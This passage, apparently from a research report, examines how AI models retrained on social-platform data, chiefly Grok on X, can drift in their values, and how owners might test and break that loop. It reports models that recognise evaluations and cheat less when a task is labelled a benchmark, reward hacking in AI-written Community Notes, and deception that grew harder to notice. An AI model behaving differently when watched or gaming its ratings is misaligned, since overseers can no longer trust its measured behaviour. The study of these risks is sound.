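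An increase in model size is one possible cause of value change between versions. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' judgments of 116 short moral scenarios with existing judgments from a sample of Americans. Each company's larger and more capable models gave answers further from the Americans' than its smaller models did. A new version with a larger base model, such as Grok 4.7, might shift in the same direction regardless of what training data came from X.

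Training also shifts a model's values. According to *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), the values of GPT, Qwen and Llama models became more concentrated from one generation to the next, and instruction training moved them in directions that varied by model. A narrowing of values alone is therefore not evidence of a feedback loop. Bhatia and colleagues also found that switching from PPO to DPO could change a model's stance even with identical data.

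A model can change without getting a new name. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found such a change but could not identify what the provider had altered. When researchers repeated identical prompts after two to four weeks, Claude models gave the same answer 97.5% to 98.8% of the time. A GPT model did so only 85.6% of the time after a few days, so the same rate of changed answers can indicate a change in one model and noise in another.

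Testing without a system prompt removes only the effect of the owner's latest instructions. The effects of model size, training method and ordinary changes in data remain.

### Training a twin outside the loop

An owner could separate these effects by training two copies of a model with the same starting weights, training method, quantity of data and instructions. One copy would post on the platform and learn from the resulting posts and reactions. The other would learn from equally recent posts and reactions by people whom the model had not influenced. A war or an election would affect both copies, so any difference in values beyond the noise would come from the feedback loop.

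Kaplan recommends that anyone who fine-tunes a model train it twice, with and without the questionable data, and test both versions. Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison between training a model on news articles it had generated and training it on articles written by humans.

On a real platform, finding data for the twin that is uninfluenced by the model is the hard part, because people copy the model's posts. Using only posts from before the model's launch would give the twin older news, which could itself change its answers. The platform's owner would have to choose some communities at random, keep the model out of them from the start, and limit how much their members read from the rest of the platform.

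Companies that test recommender systems face a related problem. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) examines the error that arises when two algorithms being compared learn from the same pool of data. It studies remedies including assigning whole clusters of users to one algorithm, keeping each algorithm's training data separate, and dividing the content as well as the users. None works best in all conditions. For a language model, dividing the content matters because a joke can spread between groups even if their members never meet. If a fifth of the loop's influence reached the twin model used for comparison, a true effect of 5 points would be measured as about 4.

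Four copies of the model would also show which channel was responsible. One would be trained on influenced posts, one on reactions to its own answers, one on both and one on neither. If a lean moved by 2 points with the posts alone, 5 with the reactions alone and 10 with both, the extra 3 points would come from the channels acting together.

The reaction channel would be easier to test, because a full test of the text channel needs a second base model. The owner would also have to repeat each training run from different random starting points, to measure how much otherwise identical models diverge by chance, and continue for several rounds to see whether the gap grows.

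### Models that recognize a test

All these comparisons depend on a model answering test questions as it would answer users. The UK AI Security Institute warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings from 凤凰网科技, in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

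A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave normally. Anthropic has measured how often its models' internal activity suggests that awareness of a test shaped a choice. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the figure was 32% of audit conversations for Claude Opus 5, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. The essay objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how much, or in which direction, the behaviour changed.

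A small experiment suggests that the wording of a task can greatly change the measured difference between model versions. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2's cheating rate was therefore 23 percentage points lower than Fable 5.1's without the line and 46 points lower with it. The results are tentative and cover a single task.

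If successive versions of a model recognized tests equally often, much of the effect on their scores would cancel when researchers compared them. If a later version recognizes tests more often, the comparison can show a change in the wrong direction. Suppose a model jeers in 30% of ordinary conversations but in 10% of the tests it recognizes, and it recognizes 30% of tests. It will jeer in 24% of tests overall. If the next version jeers in 40% of ordinary conversations, still jeers in 10% of the tests it recognizes, and recognizes 80% of tests, it will jeer in only 16% of tests. Measured jeering would fall even though users saw more of it.

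The twin comparison is less prone to this error, because copies trained alike should recognize tests about equally often. They might not if the platform's posts discuss the tests.

Kaplan looked for the problem and found no sign of it. All the questions were obviously test-like, but answers to the most test-like ones drifted no less than answers to the others. The models were small, though, and had no evident reason to hide anything. Kaplan suggests drawing questions unpredictably from real use. For Grok, researchers could use requests like those Mei and colleagues collected on X. A newer version may have trained on old requests and Grok's answers to them, so researchers would need to put recent requests to every version, including the earlier ones.

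## Tests of ways to break the loop

An owner who finds a model's values drifting can try to cut the channel causing the drift. Researchers developed most of the available remedies for other purposes, such as preventing model collapse or correcting a recommender system, and have rarely tested them over many rounds. The closest thing to a live trial is Community Notes on X, where a version of Grok writes notes and learns from a rating system designed to reward agreement across political lines.

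### Text channel: older text, labels and detectors

The simplest source of fresh data is text saved from before the model's launch. In theory, a steady share of fresh text keeps a loop from drifting. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained small language models that stayed accurate when the original stories remained in the training set.

A reserve like this becomes a smaller share of the pool as the pool grows. If it is as large as one round's additions, it makes up only an eleventh of the pool after ten rounds. To keep its share at half, engineers would have to show the model every reserved text ten times, and a model learns less from each repetition. The reserve also contains no news from after the launch and preserves whatever leanings its writers had at the time. Text from other websites stays current, but it includes quotations from the platform and a lot of chatbot output.

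Another option is to label machine-written text as it arrives. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the SpaceXAI staff who run the program, describes how X does this for Community Notes. Developers submit AI-written notes through a separate interface, and X marks those notes as AI-generated. The label depends only on how a note was submitted, so a person who pastes in a chatbot's draft counts as a human writer.

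When nobody has recorded which training texts are human, an owner has to rely on a detector. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, tested one in this setting on two small language models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2. They trained a classifier to recognize machine-written text and used its estimates for importance sampling, which changes how often each text appears in training instead of deleting the suspicious ones. This prevented collapse, and performance improved when the data contained enough human text. But the result doesn't show that a detector would also prevent value drift.

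A detector's usefulness depends on how common machine-written posts are. The table is for a hypothetical detector that catches 90% of machine-written posts and wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones.

| Machine share before filtering | Machine share after | Human posts removed per machine post removed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.6% | 0.2 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 5.5 |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 55 |

The last row is close to Grok's estimated share of posts on X. SpaceXAI doesn't need a detector to find those posts, because it knows which account wrote them. It would need one for posts by other companies' models and for chatbot answers that people post as their own. The human posts that the detector removes by mistake may also differ from the ones it keeps. If it tends to flag formal prose, people who write informally will supply a larger share of the next model's training text, and of the opinions in it.

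A perfect detector of machine-written text would still miss people's imitations of the model's posts. If the model's posts make up 1% of the text and people's imitations another 2%, removing every machine-written post leaves two thirds of the text the model influenced.

An owner could measure this copying by randomly varying the model's wording between communities. For example, the model might call a street "car-free" in some and "traffic-free" in others. If people later favoured the term used in their community, the size of the difference between the groups would show how much they copy. The test would miss any people who adopt the model's opinion without its wording.

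### Reaction channel: correcting for who saw what

Removing bad examples from the feedback does not reliably protect the reaction channel. In the booking experiment by Williams and colleagues, it made the model's deception harder to notice. Other remedies change what the feedback measures.

One method corrects likes for exposure. For example, a feed might show a jeering answer to 900 of 1,000 users and a plain answer to the other 100. If the jeering answer gets 180 likes and the plain one 30, a reward based on total likes favours jeering. Dividing each total by the chance that a user saw the answer gives the likes it would have received if everyone had seen it, which is 200 (180/0.9) for the jeering answer and 300 (30/0.1) for the plain one.

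In *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022) worked out how errors of exposure accumulate over time. Recommending an item makes people more likely to rate it, and the system uses these ratings to infer their tastes and choose what to recommend next. The researchers treated this as a chain of causes and derived an adjustment that provably breaks the loop. In the recommender simulations by Chaney and colleagues, a preliminary trial of reweighting gave users more of what they liked.

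The correction works only if every kind of user has some chance of seeing every answer. A feed that always ranks by predicted engagement gives some answers no chance, so the correction can't estimate how users would have reacted to them. The owner therefore has to show some posts at random, which makes the feed slightly worse for the people who see them. Too little randomness makes the estimate very noisy. The plain answer's corrected total of 300 has a standard error of about 46 with 100 viewers, but it would be about 145 with ten.

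Showing answers at random is harder with a language model than with a recommender system, because a model that has stopped writing plain answers leaves none to show, and the owner would also have to make it write some. When users like flattery, the corrected likes will measure that preference more accurately and still reward flattery. The correction also doesn't remove a model's incentive to change its users. Context swapping and penalties on preference shifts are meant to do that.

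### How bridging-based rating works

Bridging-based rating rewards content approved by people who usually disagree. Community Notes is the largest working example. Contributors rate each proposed note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the core of the algorithm, a matrix factorization that predicts the rating *r* that user *u* gives to note *n*:

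r_un = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i_u is how generous the user is compared with others. The product f_u · f_n measures how well the user's viewpoint matches the note's. The note's score is i_n, the approval that viewpoint can't explain.

In an invented example, eight raters lean left (f_u = −1) and four lean right (f_u = 1). All are equally generous, so i_u is zero for each. μ is 0.3.

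| | Left-leaning raters who find it helpful | Right-leaning raters who find it helpful | Overall approval | Score, i_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 8 of 8 | 1 of 4 | 75% | 0.325 |
| Note B | 6 of 8 | 3 of 4 | 75% | 0.45 |

For note A, the formula has to give an average of 1 on the left and 0.25 on the right:

- 0.3 + i_n − f_n = 1
- 0.3 + i_n + f_n = 0.25

Adding the two lines gives 0.6 + 2i_n = 1.25, so i_n is 0.325 and f_n is −0.375. For note B, both averages are 0.75, so f_n is zero and i_n is 0.45. If X showed notes that scored above 0.4, only note B would appear, although the two notes are equally popular. In this simplified version, a thousand more left-leaning raters who all liked note A would raise its approval to nearly 100% but leave its score unchanged.

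The real algorithm estimates viewpoints from the pattern of past ratings, not from a list of who leans left, and it does this at the same time as it estimates everything else. It also pulls every note's score towards zero, so a note needs a fair number of ratings to score well.

A model rewarded this way gains little by pleasing only one political side, however large or vocal. But anything both sides like raises the score. If a confident tone raised everyone's rating by 0.1, i_n would rise by 0.1 whether or not the note was accurate. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, also point out that once the algorithm has allowed for ideology, a careless rater has as much influence on a note's score as a careful one. They propose a version that accounts for rater quality and is meant to be harder to manipulate.

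### Training note writers on bridging ratings

Li and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes at X, proposed training language models on these ratings. They call it reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how several types of user would rate a draft, the algorithm would combine the predictions into an expected i_n, and training would raise that number. (*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the same name for training on citations, which measure popularity without any bridging.)

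The proposal included no trained model, but it listed ways the approach could fail. An AI writer that maximizes its score might learn to sound neutral and well sourced while being wrong, which the paper calls "helpfulness hacking". It might also settle on one bland, inoffensive style. Large numbers of AI-written notes could exhaust the volunteers who rate them, or discourage people from writing their own.

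X began accepting AI-written notes in September 2025. Three studies have since compared how often AI-written and human-written notes earn the "helpful" status that makes them visible to everyone. They are the R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, Li and Bakker's *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), and De, Slaughter and colleagues' *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026).

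| Study | Period | AI-written notes rated helpful | Human-written notes rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| R Street Institute | September 2025 to March 2026 | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Li and Bakker, posts chosen by their own AI writer | November 2025 to January 2026 | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| De and colleagues | February to May 2026 | 14.1% | 9.0% |

The middle row suggests that much of the AI writers' lead comes from their choice of posts. X offered them posts that users had already flagged as misleading. On posts like these, people's notes did about twice as well as they do in general, and better than the AI-written notes.

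Timing also complicates that comparison, because on posts with both kinds of note, two thirds of the human notes came first and so collected more ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI-written notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18.

Their analysis of 108,169 individual ratings also shows how far the notes bridged political divides. On the scale from 0 to 1, the AI-written notes' advantage among raters with viewpoint *f* was about

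0.104 − 0.087f − 0.190f²

where negative values of *f* mean left-leaning. The advantage is 0.10 both in the centre and at −0.5, but only 0.01 at 0.5. On the right it disappears at about 0.55, and on the left not until about −1. The notes may lean slightly left, or right-leaning raters may distrust the sources they cite. R Street found that AI writers often cited outlets such as Reuters, the BBC and PolitiFact. Ratings alone can't tell these explanations apart, but a model trained on them would have a reason to win over the right-leaning raters, by changing either its claims or its sources.

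Li and Bakker's writer relied on prompts and filters. X has gone further with its own Community Writer, which uses Grok 4.20 and CN Grok, a version with extra training on Community Notes data. Miller and colleagues say this training used information about what people had found helpful, but they don't specify the reward. In June 2026, the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those rated helpful, so its notes were about 1.6 times as likely to be rated helpful as other notes.

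This success can't be credited to training on ratings alone, because other models choose which posts to write about, reject weak drafts and delete notes that are doing badly, sometimes after only three ratings. X also let Grok 4.20 submit a note alongside CN Grok's on a random 10% of posts, which would allow a direct comparison of the two models, but the paper compares only the whole system with other writers. It also doesn't report whether the extra training changed CN Grok's positions on any topic. Asking both models the same contested questions would be an easy way to check.

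Bridging ratings can become part of a closed loop. By May 2026 eight AI contributors were writing 50.3% of visible notes, according to Indicator, a publication about online deception. If X trains the next CN Grok on recent notes, about half of its examples of successful notes will be machine-written. People still supply the ratings, and the method depends on their continuing to do so. Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou projected how participation would have developed if Grok had never launched on X, in a working paper described in an earlier Indicator article. In the three months after the launch, the numbers of contributors, notes and ratings all fell below that projection. The number of human-written notes then held fairly steady, at 54,000 to 70,000 a month between September 2025 and March 2026, according to R Street's data.

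Miller and colleagues see the AI-written notes as an addition to human work. On 42% of posts with a helpful note, no human had proposed one, which they take to mean that people were satisfied with the AI's. But the Community Writer was usually first on posts that attracted several writers, so some people may have planned to write a note but dropped the idea because one was already there.

A less successful experiment shows that results depend heavily on who gives the feedback. In February 2026 X introduced collaborative notes, which Grok drafts and then revises in response to ratings and written suggestions. De and colleagues found that revision made the notes more helpful, yet only 1.8% reached helpful status. The median collaborative note had five raters, compared with 23 for a human-written note. Those raters had rated several times as many notes on average as the raters of other notes.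 They were also more politically polarized, and a bridging formula can't do much when few people from the middle take part. Notes improved less when the suggestions came from people at the political extremes.

### Reaction channel: anchors that users can't move

A penalty for departing from a reference model limits how far any reward can pull. The usual version compares how probable the new model and the reference model make each answer. If *r* is an answer's reward and *w* is the weight of the penalty, training that fully balances the two gives each answer a probability proportional to

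(probability under the reference model) × e^(r/w)

If a model jeers in 10% of its answers and the reward for jeering exceeds the reward for plain answers by exactly *w*, training multiplies the odds of jeering by *e*, or about 2.72. As in the calculation based on Hardt's theory, the outcome over several rounds depends on which model is used as the reference.

| Reference model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
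|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original | 10% | 23% | 23% | 23% | 23% |
| The previous round's | 10% | 23% | 45% | 69% | 94% |

The best experimental support comes from the restarts by Roe and colleagues, though these did not isolate the effect of the penalty.

A fixed reference preserves the original model's faults as well as its strengths. It also creates a problem when the company moves to a new base model. If the new model has already learned from recent platform posts, using it as the new reference preserves any drift in those posts.

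Engineers who watch only the average size of the penalty can miss serious harm to a few people. For example, a model might go from encouraging harmful plans in 1% of its conversations with a vulnerable 2% of users to encouraging them in 75%. Averaged over all users, its departure from the reference would be about 0.06. Raising jeering from 10% to 23% for everyone would produce a larger average departure, about 0.07, even though the change is milder.

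The second kind of anchor is a written statement of values. Another language model checks each answer against the statement and supplies the reward, so the reward doesn't depend on users' reactions. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) tested a related method in which the judge uses a checklist of criteria. Models trained this way did significantly better than models whose judge gave each answer a single overall rating. The researchers wanted to improve answers to questions that have no automatic test, and they did not track a model's values through repeated retraining.

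Written criteria still leave the model open to influence from the people who revise them. If a company changes its criteria whenever users complain or engagement falls, reactions on the platform will still shape the model, only more slowly. An owner can also rewrite the criteria at will, much as one of Grok's political answers changed within a day of Musk's complaint. If the company published every revision with its reasons, outsiders could at least distinguish deliberate edits from drift.

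The judge can drift even if nobody changes the text. If a company always uses its newest model as the judge, and that model was trained on a lot of jeering, it may start to count mild jeering as "respectful". Keeping an old judge avoids this, but an old judge lacks information about recent events. A compromise would be to have both judges score the same answers and ask people to review the disagreements.

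### Context channel: hiding the model's own posts

An owner can cut the context channel by removing the model's posts from its search results, along with posts that quote or discuss the model. This requires no retraining, and it would be the easiest remedy to test. Engineers could give one fixed model the same requests with and without those posts in its search results and compare the answers.

The existing evidence comes from substitutes for that test. In the experiment by Shao and colleagues, misleading ratings swayed models only when a record of the ratings was in the context. That supports hiding such records, but none of the records in the experiment came from a public feed. xAI told Grok to distrust search results about its own identity, but the company's explanation included no comparison of Grok's answers with and without the instruction.

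People often question Grok about its earlier answers in a thread. If those posts are hidden, it can't respond sensibly to "you just said the opposite." A filter could apply only to search, not to the current thread, but then hostile threads like those of July 2025 would still reach the model. So would people's paraphrases of its posts, as happened when Grok 4 picked up its "surname" from a meme.

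The Community Writer, by contrast, deliberately consults its own past work. Before it submits a draft, a filter compares the draft with the writer's 100 most recent helpful notes and with 100 that raters had rejected or the writer had deleted, to avoid repeating mistakes. This also lets ratings influence the writer within hours, without changing any weights. At June's rate of about 130 successful notes a day, the 100 helpful examples covered less than a day, so one unusual day of ratings could affect which notes the system submitted the next day. A bad lesson should also disappear soon as new examples replace old ones, unless the filter keeps blocking the notes that would have disproved it. Miller and colleagues don't report how the writer performs without this filter.

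### Slower retraining, rollback and outside audit

One remedy that applies to every channel is to retrain less often, which gives people time to notice a fault before the next version inherits it. If a fault takes a week to notice and a company retrains every five hours, as Cursor sometimes does, 33 more versions will have learned from the faulty version's data. With monthly retraining, there will usually be none. The company reports don't compare drift at two retraining speeds, and in theory slowing down delays the end point without changing it. Waiting also has a drawback, since Meta found that training on conversations with its latest model increased engagement more than training on conversations with older models.

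Release tests work only if failing them can stop a release. OpenAI promised this after an update to GPT-4o made it flatter users. The tests also need to compare every version with the original. If a company checks only that each version scores no more than one point below the last, the score can fall ten points over ten releases without a failed test.

Restoring an earlier model took OpenAI about a day. If the owner of a social platform did the same, the faulty version's posts would remain, along with people's copies of them and the accounts that users had started to follow. The owner would also have to delete or mark the posts from the faulty period and keep the reactions to them out of later training.

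Community Notes automatically limits how many notes an AI writer may submit, without waiting for anyone to decide on a rollback. X bases the limit on the writer's hit rate, which is its helpful notes minus its unhelpful ones, divided by all the notes that count. A writer with a hit rate of 20% may submit 500 notes a day, and one with 10% only 50. If a model's notes become less acceptable across political lines, it loses most of its daily allowance within a couple of weeks. The limit would not tighten in response to a change that raters liked.

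Outside audits depend on access. Because X publishes the notes and ratings, researchers at universities and a think tank could check the AI writers independently, and outsiders can see that people's notes do better on the posts AI writers choose. Nobody outside SpaceXAI has a comparable record of the signals used to train the Grok that answers users. To check for drift, auditors would need old versions of the model, the instructions each one ran with, and a list of the data used to train each one.

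### Legal limits on training with users' posts

Data protection law can stop a company from using some posts. In the European Union, a company needs a legal basis to train on personal data, and people can object. Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads enforcement against X, which has its European headquarters in Dublin. The commission's review of its work with AI developers, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), treats legal basis and the right to object as separate issues.

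The commission has two formal inquiries into Grok. The first, opened in April 2025, concerns whether X lawfully trained Grok on Europeans' public posts, so it is directly relevant to the text channel. The second began in February 2026, after users found that Grok would make sexualized images of real people from ordinary photos. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* describes that scandal. The commission does not appear to have published a decision in either case by early December 2026.

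Ireland's Data Protection Commission has acted faster through informal pressure. In November 2026 it asked X to stop training on information about other people that Grok Bot, X's AI agent, had gathered. X confirmed that it had suspended the practice, according to a Politico report relayed in EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*. On 4 December the commission announced that several companies, which it didn't name, had dropped plans to train on private messages accessed through AI agents (*DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools*, 2026). Neither step stops X from training on public posts.

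Opt-out rules protect privacy, but they could also strengthen the loop by increasing the share of training text that the model wrote itself. Suppose a model writes 10% of the available text, and 30% of the human text becomes unavailable because people opt out. If the company keeps all the model's posts, their share rises to nearly 14%. Opting out can also change the political balance of the remaining human text. If two political groups write equally much, and 30% of the first group's text but only 10% of the second's is withdrawn, the first group's share falls from 50% to 44%.

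Miller and colleagues note that X's terms forbid developers to train foundation models on its content. If other companies obey, their models will learn less from Grok's posts and return less of that material to X, but the rule doesn't stop Grok from learning from its own posts.

### Evidence for each remedy

| Remedy | Channel | Best evidence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve of older text | Text | Keeping the original stories preserved accuracy in small models (Gerstgrasser and colleagues) | Effect on values, and how to keep the model up to date |
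| Detecting machine text | Text | Prevented collapse in two small models (Drayson and colleagues) | People's imitations of the model |
| Correcting for exposure | Reaction | Proof for recommender systems (Krauth and colleagues) | Answers the model has stopped writing |
| Bridging-based rating | Reaction | AI-written notes on X did well with raters from the left and centre (Li and Bakker) | Tastes that all sides share, and the effect on the writer's own positions |
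| Fixed reference model | Reaction | Restarting from the original nearly stopped traits from growing (Roe and colleagues) | Separating the penalty from the restart |
| Written values | Reaction | Checklists beat single overall ratings (*Rubrics as Rewards*) | Who revises the text, and drift in the judge |
| Hiding the model's own posts | Context | Models without a misleading record never followed it (Shao and colleagues) | A comparison on a live platform |
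| Slower retraining | All | Calculation only | A comparison of drift at two speeds |
| Release tests and rollback | All | OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o in about a day | Posts and habits that outlast the faulty model |
| Outside audit | All | Independent studies of Community Notes data | Access to Grok's old versions and training records |
| Legal limits | Text and reaction | X suspended training on data gathered by Grok Bot (EconoTimes) | Public posts, and the model's own |
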